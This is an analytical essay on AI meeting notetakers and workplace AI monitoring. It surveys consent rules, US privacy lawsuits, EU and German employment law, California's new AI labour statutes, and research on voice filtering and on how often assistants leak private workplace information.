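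Recording can also continue after someone leaves a meeting. According to Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), an American engineering firm dismissed a scientist, Lindsay Waninger, during a remote meeting with three colleagues in February 2025. The notetaker Fireflies kept recording after she left the call, then sent her the transcript. In it, someone hopes her replacement will be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. Her colleagues presumably did not mean her to have the transcript, and if any of them had been able to stop the recording without her, she might have had no evidence.

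Most AI assistants have no role for people like Farid and Ines. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built for one user that ended up affecting other people. It defines a "non-user" as someone who doesn't operate the assistant but is affected by the information it holds, by its sensors in a shared space, or by what it produces or does. The usual chat format puts all human input under a single "user" role, so an assistant can mistake a bystander's speech for its owner's.

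The review identifies five ways in which other people become involved and five kinds of risk, and finds that existing remedies cover those risks unevenly. It can't show how common the harms are because Chen and colleagues included only studies that demonstrated or argued for a specific risk. After reading the full texts, they rejected 65 studies that did neither.

### Four rules for the same meeting

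A meeting's host can give permission only for their own words, not for those of another participant, such as Farid. Letting the host decide for everyone is therefore not enough, although it is the simplest rule and suits a host who only wants accurate minutes.

A company could instead give notice and let anyone who objects leave. That works for a public webinar, where people lose little by leaving. But Tomas can't easily walk out of his manager's meeting, and Farid might lose the order he came to discuss if he left. Marta won't hear the announcement unless the software repeats it for each person who joins.

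If the company requires unanimous agreement, Farid can refuse and stay in the meeting. But his refusal takes the transcript away from eleven others, perhaps including a colleague who is hard of hearing and follows the discussion through live captions.

If the software records only those who agree, nobody has a veto and nobody's voice is captured against their will, but the replies can reveal what was left out. If Tomas mentions a hospital appointment and Jonas says he is sorry about the hospital, removing Tomas's sentence does not keep the information private. A partial transcript can also mislead a manager who later reads Jonas's long defence of the schedule without the objection he was answering.

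The choice should probably depend on what happens after the meeting. Notice may be enough for a transcript that only the participants can open and that the company deletes after a week. The case for a veto is much stronger if software will score people's voices or a vendor will train its models on them. None of these rules gives Ines a say, so protecting her requires limits on what the company keeps about absent people and how it uses that information.

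### What a veto costs

Suppose each of the twelve participants has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95 to the power of twelve, or about 54 per cent, so at least one person objects in about 46 per cent of meetings. The chance of at least one objection is 14 per cent with three participants and 79 per cent with thirty. A company could therefore lose nearly half its transcripts of twelve-person meetings even though almost everyone is content with recording.

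Real objections are unlikely to be independent. The twelve people would block only 5 per cent of meetings if they all objected to the same sensitive ones, but 60 per cent if no two of them objected to the same meeting. A standing team with one firm objector would never have a transcript, while another team might always have one. The loss is also smaller than the percentages may make it seem, because the meetings still take place and somebody can take notes.

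These figures are based on the assumption that people who mind will say so. The pressure that made Tomas's yes uninformative is greater in a group meeting, because he would be both refusing his manager and depriving ten other people of a transcript. He may also take the others' silence as a sign that they don't mind, while they interpret his silence the same way.

If only one in five of those who mind speak up, each participant's chance of objecting falls to 1 per cent, and the group blocks recording in 11 per cent of meetings. In another 35 per cent, somebody minds but nobody speaks, and the recording goes ahead. The host would hear no objection in nearly nine meetings in ten and might conclude that everyone is comfortable. The one-in-five figure is an illustration, and a host who asks aloud cannot find out the real one.

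It would be better to ask each person privately beforehand and tell the host only whether to record. Even this gives limited secrecy, because if a weekly meeting has no transcript only when Farid attends, everyone will soon guess who refused.

### Recording law in the United States

In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to intercept a conversation if one party to it consents. Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that this exception doesn't apply when the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong.

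States can be stricter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* distinguishes one-party states, where one participant's consent is enough, from all-party states, which require everyone's. In a one-party state, the consenting participant can be the person recording, so Farid and the host may each record the other. In an all-party state, staying after a clear announcement can often count as consent, so in practice people have something closer to notice and the option to leave than a real veto. When a meeting spans both kinds of state, a cautious company follows the stricter law.

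Most of the important notetaker cases are in California, an all-party consent state. Section 632 of its Invasion of Privacy Act forbids recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties, and section 631 forbids intercepting communications in transit. A participant can't be an outside eavesdropper on their own conversation, so liability depends heavily on whether the notetaker's maker counts as a tool of the host, like a tape recorder, or as a separate listener.

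Courts have not settled on one answer. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in a case about Invoca, a company that analyses phone calls, the court asked whether Invoca could use the data for its own purposes. The court let an eavesdropping claim proceed based on allegations that Invoca could use the data this way and did. By contrast, in January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a federal wiretap claim over AI transcription of calls to a dental company, treating the transcription as part of the phone provider's ordinary business.

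Illinois has a separate requirement for voiceprints, which are templates of the characteristics of people's voices that software can use to recognise them. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must tell people in writing that it is collecting their voiceprint, why and for how long, and must get a written release from them. Each speaker has to give this release, so a meeting host can't sign for everyone. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data within three years of the person's last contact with it. The penalty is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

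### The lawsuits against notetaker companies

In February 2025 Justin Brewer took part in a Zoom meeting where somebody else was using the notetaker Otter. Brewer had no Otter account. That August he sued the company in a federal court in California. His complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), alleges that Otter asked only the host for permission, and didn't ask even the host if they had linked an Otter account to the meeting platform. Otter had a setting to email participants a warning in advance, but it was off by default. Otter's privacy policy asked account holders to make sure they had permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties".

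Brewer mainly objects to the use of his words for training. He says he had no reason to suspect that Otter, and not just the person who had invited its software, would keep what he said and use it to improve its speech recognition. The court combined his suit with three others. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) sorts the combined claims into wiretapping, unauthorised access to computers, collection of voiceprints, and Californian claims about unfair business practices and privacy.

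Otter replied that it can't be a third-party interceptor because it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). It also denied that anyone was injured, and argued that the plaintiffs "do not plausibly allege that they disclosed private or sensitive information" (quoted in MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims*, 2026).

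On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai continue, including those under the federal Wiretap Act, the Californian act and the Illinois voiceprint law. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, as MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports. Otter's alleged use of conversations to develop its own products made it plausible that the company was an eavesdropper and not merely the host's tool.

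Clifford Chance overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that Otter was an eavesdropper. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Nobody has yet proved what Otter did with the recordings.

O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, a consultant's article for wealth managers, reports that claims of invasion of privacy survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, because calling a conversation "sensitive" was not enough. Plaintiffs may therefore have to reveal what a conversation was about in order to complain that someone recorded it. The article also reports that Lee found it plausible that the recording served a wrongful purpose, which would remove the protection of one-party consent. If that theory succeeds at trial, a host's agreement may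 not protect such a vendor under federal law, even in a state that requires only one party's consent.

A later suit concerns a notetaker that participants can't see. Granola takes sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. Bleicher and Landis report that the alleged wrong in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, which began in July 2026, is this same feature, which Granola uses as a selling point. People who don't know about a notetaker can't consent to it. Granola can post a message in the chat or put a watermark on the user's video, but only if the user turns these notices on. On some plans, Granola also trains on anonymised meeting data unless the user opts out, a choice the other participants don't have.

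Account holders have had more difficulty in court. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet, partly because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The plaintiffs also had no standing to seek an order against the features, because they could switch the features off. They have since amended their complaint. Meta also won the dismissal of a Californian voiceprint suit after a judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). A guest like Farid has not accepted any terms and has no setting to turn the features off.

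In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), Katelin Cruz alleges that Fireflies collected her voiceprint when she was a guest at an Illinois organisation's online meeting in November 2025, although she had no account and had signed nothing. She accepts that the software can notify participants that it is present, but says it doesn't notify them about voiceprints. Because Fireflies advertises that its software can tell speakers apart, she infers that it makes voiceprints.

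That inference is open to dispute. Software can separate "speaker 1" from "speaker 2" within one meeting without being able to recognise either of them in a later one. According to Law360's *Basich et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2026), Microsoft makes a similar argument in defending Teams, saying that its routine transcription doesn't identify people and so creates no voiceprints. In *Delgado v. Meta*, however, a federal court refused to end a voiceprint case before trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes from the case that companies run a risk if they process voice data in ways that could identify people, even if they never use it for that purpose.

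These suits target the makers of the software, and none of the rulings settles what an employer owes the people in its meetings. Corporate lawyers have already begun removing AI notetakers from meetings before they start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026).

Under the EU's GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use what participants say and any information about people they discuss. Since employees' consent is rarely valid, an employer will usually rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the interests of everyone affected. It must tell participants what it records, why, and how long it keeps the data. With some exceptions, it must also tell absent people whose data it uses. A vendor that trains on recordings for its own purposes needs its own legal ground. Stricter rules apply to voice data used to identify someone. Some countries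 also have criminal laws on recording, such as Germany, where it is an offence to record private speech without authorisation.

### Showing, pausing and filtering

Software could make several of these rules easier to follow. If Marta joins late, she can see that the meeting is being recorded from a visible sign, such as a banner or a named notetaker in the list of participants. She can't see from this whether software will also analyse her voice or whether a vendor will train on it. In another case that Bleicher and Landis describe, a plaintiff heard that her call to a restaurant "will be recorded". She argues that this didn't notify her that an outside AI company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes.

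A pause button gives people some control over what follows. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* notes that some notetakers let only the host or subscriber manage the settings, while others let every participant pause or stop the transcription. Brewer's complaint cites Read AI as one that lets anyone stop the recording, with or without an account. If Farid had such a button, he could stop the recording at any point, and the group could discuss Ines off the record. But he would have to press it in front of the others, before anyone said anything sensitive. The gap in the transcript would also show when the group had something it didn't want recorded. The legal documents describe which controls exist, but not how often guests feel able to use them.

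A more ambitious design captures only the voice of the device's owner. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents CONCORD, a system that compares incoming speech with the owner's voice and keeps only what matches. If Alice tells Bob to meet her at eight, Bob's device doesn't record her, so his assistant has a record that he agreed to a meeting but not of the time. It first looks for the time in Bob's own data, such as his calendar and location. If that fails, it asks Alice's assistant, which answers or refuses depending on how sensitive the detail is and how close the two people seem. If they are professional contacts, Alice's assistant needs her approval before sharing even harmless details, and it withholds anything more sensitive.

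The researchers tested the voice filter on audio from 232 YouTube videos. It wrongly accepted 0.8 per cent of the segments spoken by other people. At that rate, if Marta spoke for three minutes of an hour-long meeting and her colleagues spoke for the rest, her device would keep about 18 two-second snippets of their speech. It is unclear how much of the owner's speech the filter catches, because the paper reports a detection rate of 99.2 per cent and a miss rate of about 12 per cent, which should add up to 100.

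Srivastava and colleagues tested the rest of CONCORD on artificial dialogues between two people. It found 91 per cent of the missing details, shared information in 86 per cent of the cases where sharing was appropriate, and withheld it in 97 per cent of the cases where it wasn't. A standard prompting method withheld information almost as reliably (94 per cent) but shared it in only 12 per cent of the appropriate cases, so CONCORD's advantage is mainly that it shares information when it should. A meeting of twelve people would be harder because the system would have to reject more voices and judge more relationships.

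The filter also protects people's voices better than their information, because Bob may repeat what Alice said. Owner-only capture protects a guest only if nobody can combine the separate records. An employer that installed the system on all twelve laptops and pooled the results would have a nearly complete transcript again.

### What an assistant repeats to the group

Agreement to a recording may also cover less than people expect if an AI assistant can use the recording later. For example, an assistant that has notes from Marta's one-to-one with human resources might use them to answer a question about her availability in the team chat, where everyone can read the answer.

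*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation, built from 562 artificial workplace conversations. In each, a language model speaks for one employee in a team of 20. It has notes from earlier private conversations that mix useful facts with a sensitive one, such as a health condition, a family responsibility or an immigration problem. A colleague then asks an ordinary question, for example about scheduling. A good answer would be that the employee can't take on extra work this month, with no mention of the illness behind it. A second model judges whether the answer reveals the sensitive fact.

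To measure the effect of a group setting, the researchers gave each model the same material twice, once as a private exchange with one colleague and once as a group chat. Both times, they told the model who should not receive the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 revealed it in 14 per cent of the private exchanges and 27 per cent of the group chats. The rate rose from 10 to 23 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41 to 63 per cent for Qwen3 14B, a smaller model that a company could run on its own computers. Only one of the seven models did slightly better in the group chats.

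One explanation is that the model has more to keep track of. With three secrets and 19 colleagues, there are 57 combinations of secret and recipient, and an answer in the group chat has to be appropriate for all of them at once. Existing defences only partly reduced the leaks and made the answers less useful. Stronger models released since then may do better. Employers still have a reason to keep notes from private meetings out of an assistant that answers in group chats, whatever the participants agreed to.

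Ruzzetti and colleagues measured leaks of the employee's own secrets, so their benchmark doesn't measure how often an assistant would repeat what it learned about Farid or Ines. Ines is harder to protect than Farid. Owner-only capture wouldn't remove the ten minutes about her, because her colleagues spoke those words and each of them can agree to have their own voice recorded. The company would have to decide what the assistant may keep about people who weren't in the meeting, and who may ask it about them.

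## What protects employees where individual consent is too weak?

Tomas can object to a recording only in front of the manager who will soon decide whether he keeps his job, and Ines can't object to a discussion of her held while she is elsewhere. They need rules that bind their employer regardless of consent. Such rules exist, though they differ a good deal between countries. An employer may have to justify its monitoring, or negotiate it with the staff's representatives before it starts. The law may also ban a use, or allow the monitoring but restrict which decisions the employer can base on it.

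### Legitimate interests and impact assessments

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) analyse the three conditions an employer in the EU must meet to rely on its legitimate interests instead of consent. The employer must have a lawful and genuine interest, such as preventing theft. The monitoring must be necessary for that interest, so it fails this condition if something less intrusive would work about as well. The employer must also weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people it monitors, and may go ahead only if theirs don't outweigh its own.

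Consent doesn't show that monitoring is useful, because employees can agree to a pointless scheme as easily as a useful one. Even a good reason for monitoring may not be enough to justify it. Employers often cite network security, but the Board warned in its draft that some security measures involve extensive analysis of messages and metadata, according to the National Law Review. This affects how the employer's interests are weighed against employees' rights. The Board adopted the final version on 10 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

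Article 35 of the GDPR also requires a written impact assessment before monitoring begins if the monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The employer must describe the system, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to employees and the measures to reduce those risks. If the risk would still be high with those measures in place, the employer must consult the regulator first. Two of the warning signs regulators look for are usually enough to require an assessment, and software that scores employees' meetings shows three, since it monitors people systematically, scores them, and is used on people who depend on the organisation.

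The main weakness is that the employer does the weighing itself. It need not publish the assessment, and must seek employees' views only "where appropriate". An employee can object under Article 21, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds. But Tomas would have to identify himself to use that right. Regulators usually investigate only after a complaint. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a property company €40,000 for using software that counted 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse movement as inactivity and took regular screenshots. The company had never carried out an impact assessment.

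### A burnout scan under Bărbulescu

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 states of the Council of Europe, set out a more detailed test in the case of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Romania. His employer had told him to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers, and it banned personal use of company equipment. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for nine days, found some to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him.

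Bărbulescu lost in the Romanian courts and, in 2016, before a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights. In 2017, the Court's seventeen-judge Grand Chamber found that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgment, *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, holds that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

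The European Court of Human Rights' question-and-answer document *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) lists six matters that national courts should examine. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees wants a language model to read all their chat messages, including private ones, and send managers the names of people who seem close to burnout.

The first protection is notice. The company must tell employees clearly and in advance what kind of monitoring it plans, which it can do in one email. A sentence in the handbook about monitoring "for business purposes" isn't enough, because nobody would gather from it that software scans their private messages for signs of exhaustion.

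The next factor is how far the monitoring goes. The Court distinguishes the flow of messages from their content, and considers whether the employer monitors all messages or only some, for how long, and how many people see the results. The scan does badly on nearly all of these because it covers the content of every message indefinitely, and any manager might receive a name.

The company must also have legitimate reasons for monitoring, and stronger ones for reading the content of communications. It has a respectable case here, because burnout does serious harm and European employers have a legal duty to protect their staff's health.

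The scan probably fails on the fourth factor, whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The company could run an anonymous survey, count meeting hours and late-night messages without reading the messages, or hire more people for short-staffed teams. It would have to show why these were not enough, even though the accuracy of its detector is doubtful.

A court would then consider the consequences for employees and whether the company used the results for its declared aim. Offering a flagged employee a lighter workload fits that aim, but dropping them from a promotion list does not. The last factor is safeguards. At a minimum, these must prevent the employer from reading messages unless it has told employees beforehand that it might. The company could also send flags to an occupational doctor instead of a manager, and let employees dispute them.

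The six factors have no fixed weights, so a court could weigh them differently. But the scan as proposed would probably fail, while a tool that counted after-hours messages and showed the count only to the employee might well pass. The GDPR also restricts the use of health data more tightly than other personal data, and doesn't accept legitimate interests as a sufficient reason for using it. The company could reply that the World Health Organization classes burnout as an "occupational phenomenon" and not a disease, but that reply is weak if the software looks for exhaustion and low mood.

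Bărbulescu's case also shows the limits of this protection. It took ten years, and the Court awarded him legal costs but no damages. The Court ruled against Romania because its courts had not asked the right questions, so a national court that asks all six might satisfy the Court even if it sides with the employer. Chatzinikolaou (2017), a legal researcher at Ghent University, warned soon afterwards that whether employees could be complacent depended on the grounds of the decision.

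Under the European Court of Human Rights' ruling, employers can still restrict private messages where necessary and dismiss people for private internet use. The Register's *Give staff privacy at work, Euro human rights court tells bosses* (2017) quotes Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, as saying that employers may no longer forbid private communication at work, which goes further than the ruling did.

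### What notice settles in the United States

Dixon summarized the argument that had defeated Bărbulescu in the earlier rulings as "We've given you notice, you have no right to privacy in the workplace," and called it "basically the US argument". In Europe, notice is one of six factors that courts consider. In American privacy suits, the employee normally has to show a reasonable expectation of privacy, and a clear policy can remove that expectation before the court considers the employer's reasons.

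But notice isn't always decisive. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), Hillsides, a home for abused children, had hidden a camera in an office that two employees shared, because somebody was using a computer there at night to view pornography. California's Supreme Court agreed that the two women could reasonably expect nobody to film them secretly. They still lost, because the intrusion was not offensive enough. Hillsides had a serious purpose, aimed the camera at the night-time user and never recorded either woman. This reasoning resembles the European weighing in several respects, but the court did not require Hillsides to prove that no less intrusive method existed. In Europe, that requirement would be the biggest obstacle to the burnout scan.

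In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), New Jersey's highest court protected an employee's emails to her lawyer. The company's policy was vague, but the court added that even an unambiguous policy would not have allowed the company to read them, because the public has an interest in people being able to consult lawyers in confidence. American law therefore also limits what employers can do by giving notice, but the limit in *Stengart* protects only the relationship between lawyer and client, so an employee who tells a colleague in a chat message that she can't cope has no comparable protection.

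### Works councils and unions

Justification tests usually apply after the employer has chosen its software. German law gives employees an earlier say through the works council, an elected body with legal rights to be consulted on some decisions and to agree to others. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act covers the introduction and use of technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts have long read this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. This covers almost all office software, because it keeps logs.

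If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, whose decision binds both. Until then, the works council can ask a court to stop the employer from using the system. Since 2021, the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert. In 2022, the Federal Labour Court confirmed that introducing Microsoft Office 365 requires co-determination because the software allows central monitoring. If a company runs the software centrally for several sites, the company-wide works council negotiates for all of them.

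This arrangement avoids several problems with individual consent. Tomas doesn't have to reveal that he minds, because council members raise the objection, and the law protects them against dismissal. The council can also negotiate details that a single employee couldn't influence, such as which reports the administrator switches off, who may open a transcript and how long the company keeps it.

But fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council to negotiate for them. A council's right to negotiate over monitoring also depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to block ChatGPT at a manufacturer, because employees used it through their own accounts and the company had no access to the data. The ruling is sensible for monitoring by the employer, but it leaves the council without this right over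 what the chatbot's maker collects.

Elsewhere, this protection comes mostly from unions. Spain's national agreement for the banking industry, signed in January 2021, has one of the clearest provisions on AI. It gives bank employees the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables, except where the law allows it, and to ask for a person to step in if they disagree with a decision. If a bank uses digital models to make staffing decisions without human intervention, it must tell the employees' representatives what data the algorithm uses, how it works and how the bank evaluates its results. These rights apply to everyone the agreement covers, including people who would never have asked for them. However, they depend heavily on the decision being fully automated, so a bank could avoid the duty to inform by having somebody approve each result.

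American employers with a unionised workforce must bargain over some kinds of monitoring, such as hidden cameras. But only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees belong to a union, so most have nobody to bargain for them. Unions are stronger in the public sector, but even there, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2026 that would have given unions 45 days' notice before an employer bought or introduced AI affecting their members, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026).

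One objection is that a majority can't consent for a dissenter. If 900 of 1,000 employees want AI notes of their meetings and Marta doesn't, their votes don't amount to her consent. This problem is worse when the software makes more mistakes about some people than others. The employees it assesses accurately may form the majority, and an autistic employee whose attention it misjudges may be outvoted every time.

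A works council's agreement removes one obstacle to the employer's plan but leaves Marta's own rights in place, so the objection is right about consent but wrong about what the council does. Germany's Federal Labour Court enforced this distinction in 2004, when it struck down a conciliation committee's ruling that allowed extensive video surveillance at a Deutsche Post mail centre, because the surveillance interfered too much with the workers' personal rights. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that works agreements about employee data must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that judges may review them fully. The employee who brought that case eventually won €200 from an employer that had loaded staff data into the Workday personnel system, including details that went beyond its works agreement.

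A collective agreement is therefore best seen as an extra condition on the employer. It can make monitoring fairer for everyone, but it can't make disproportionate monitoring lawful. An employee who objects can still go to court, though few will sue for €200.

### The EU's ban on emotion recognition

Unlike these other protections, a ban doesn't require the employee to refuse, negotiate or prove that the monitoring was disproportionate. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited the sale or use of AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, even if the employee consents. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

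The only exceptions are for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind courts, interpret these narrowly and would not allow general monitoring of stress at work or systems for detecting burnout or depression. Tiredness counts as a physical state, not an emotion, so a lorry's fatigue alarm isn't affected. The guidelines would allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect appraisal or promotion. This resembles the private coaching for which Marta's consent seemed most credible.

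The guidelines leave a large gap for written messages. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning data from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. The Commission applies that limit to the ban as well, so the ban covers analysing the rhythm of someone's typing, which is a behavioural characteristic, but not the sentiment of the text. An employer therefore may not infer anger from Jonas's voice, but apparently may infer it from his emails.

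This reading could be challenged, since the article itself doesn't mention biometric data. If it stands, an employer might avoid the ban by transcribing a meeting and analysing only the words. The company-wide burnout scan would also fall outside the ban, because it analyses chat messages. The GDPR and the six *Bărbulescu* factors would still apply to the scan, but somebody would have to bring a case to enforce them.

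### California's AB 1883

On 30 September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). One of them, AB 1883, forbids employers to use workplace surveillance tools with AI to recognise an employee's "emotional state" or make inferences or predictions about it (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). It also forbids using these tools to collect employees' neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity.

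California's ban on predicting emotions covers more than biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it as limited to that data. The statute defines a surveillance tool as anything, other than direct observation by a person, that collects employees' data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviour. The ban therefore seems to cover software that judges Jonas's mood from his emails, which the Commission would allow in Europe. The Californian law also has no exception for private training. An employer would probably break it by giving Marta a coaching tool that rated how cheerful she sounded, even if she wanted the tool and only she saw the rating. The tool could still tell her how long she talked.

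The law's treatment of safety is less clear. It doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that an employer may infer emotions for safety reasons, or only that ordinary safety tools remain legal. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) reads it the second way. But the legislature removed a condition in an April draft that expressly denied the safety exception to tools that infer emotions, which supports the first reading. Until a court decides, an employer can't be sure whether it may use an AI camera that looks for angry drivers.

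The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Barnes & Thornburg point out that the total depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a company scores the mood of 40 employees in a weekly meeting for 50 weeks. The maximum penalty is $500 if the whole practice is one violation, $20,000 if each employee counts once, and $1 million if each employee counts at each meeting.

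The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the ban. Earlier drafts also let workers and their unions sue for damages, and required the Commissioner to act, which the final law only permits. The signed version still refers to an employee recovering a penalty, which may be left over from an earlier draft. Employees may also be able to sue under a separate California statute, which lets them seek many labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, but nobody has tested this yet.

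The drafts covered much more than emotions. At various stages they would have prohibited most uses of facial recognition, drawing conclusions from the way someone walks, and inferring a worker's religion, disability or veteran status. They would also have prohibited inferring that workers were engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis for legislators, quotes one supporter, the California Federation of Labor Unions, on Perceptyx, a survey company that said it could build a "union vulnerability index" of the groups most likely to unionise.

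The bill no longer covers independent contractors either, so it wouldn't protect someone like Farid if he worked for himself. An earlier version banned any AI tool "capable of" reading emotions, whereas the final one bans using a tool to read them. A company can therefore keep a notetaker that includes sentiment scores as long as it doesn't use them. That is reasonable, but inspectors will find it harder to check how a company uses a tool than what the tool can do.

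Business groups had fair objections to the broader bill. They argued that a security camera can't turn itself off during a strike, and that a company's mail server stores messages about union business along with everything else. A coalition of local governments feared that a court might outlaw ID badges and Microsoft Teams. The committee replied that amendments already allowed the tools and prohibited only certain purposes. The legislature later removed most of the disputed purposes from the bill.

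The groups also listed uses of the technology they thought should stay legal, such as detecting shouts for help, unsafe driving and inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, replied that employers could do all of these just as well by other means. That is plausible for most of the list, since software can detect a shout by its volume without inferring whether the person is frightened. But Oakland Privacy offered no evidence that it is true of every use listed.

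AB 1331, which Newsom signed the same day, shrank even more. An early version would have kept surveillance out of break rooms and cafeterias and required employers to disable their tools during breaks. Fisher Phillips' *The 3 biggest concerns for California employers* objected that this ignored cybersecurity. The final law covers only bathrooms, according to CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026). It leaves out break rooms, where people are much more likely to talk about their boss. Employees may leave surveillance tools outside the bathroom, with some exceptions, but employers may still log when they go in and out.

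### Does the ban reach a team's mood?

AB 1883 refers to "an individual's" emotional state, but many products report on teams. Whether a team report breaks the law probably depends on how the software produces it.

Suppose a system rates the mood of each of twelve employees, averages the ratings and tells the manager only that the team scored 61 out of 100. The system has still made an inference about each employee. The law prohibits making such inferences, whether or not anyone sees them, so hiding the individual ratings or deleting them a second later shouldn't help the employer.

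The case is harder if the software never rates a person. An employer could use a language model to analyse 400 messages with the names removed and report that the team sounds frustrated by a deadline. The wording would give the employer a good argument that a team isn't an individual, and that the legislature could have written "employees' emotional states" to include groups. But Californian courts interpret labour laws generously in employees' favour, and a model that detects frustration in a message has arguably detected it in the writer. The employer could reply that it classified only the text, but that reasoning would also permit software that labelled Jonas's emails one by one, so the ban would mean very little for written communication.

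Averages of individual scores are most likely illegal, and the legality of summaries of pooled text is uncertain, at least until the Labor Commissioner or a court takes a position. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a similar case as prohibited. Their example is software that monitors the emotional tone of hybrid teams from voices and images in video calls, even if the employer's aim is to prevent conflict.

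### Limits on what employers may decide

Some laws regulate how an employer uses data it already has. They could help someone like Jonas, whose talk time might otherwise end up in a layoff file. His consent to the recording does little to protect him from that, because he gave it long before anyone thought of dismissing him.

California's SB 947 takes this approach from 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result that the person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can request a description of the data about them that the system used. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors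 enforce this law too, and the penalty is $500 per violation. The law also forbids using such a system to infer protected characteristics, such as religion or disability.

If Jonas were dismissed mainly because of a low collaboration score, somebody would have to check the score. But the reviewer may corroborate it with the same data that produced it. The meeting records would confirm that he spoke for 62 per cent of the time, but not whether that made him a bad colleague. A June draft had required an independent investigation. Human review can also be a formality. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in some decisions to deactivate drivers.

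The word "primarily" also limits the notice requirement. An employer that treats a score as one consideration among seven owes the employee no notice, so the employee may never learn that there was a score. If a case reaches court and the use of such a system comes to light, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the score or that it followed the rules. This shift in the burden of proof would help people in the position of the Meta plaintiffs, who weren't in the room. The law doesn't cover pay, promotion or appraisals.

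The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes the June draft as forbidding employers to "predict or take adverse action" against workers for using their legal rights. The signed law has "predict and take", so a company could apparently estimate which teams might unionise without breaking this provision, as long as it didn't punish anybody. The legislature also dropped a ban on basing employment decisions on predictions of workers' behaviour, beliefs or intentions. That ban would have covered estimates of who is likely to resign.

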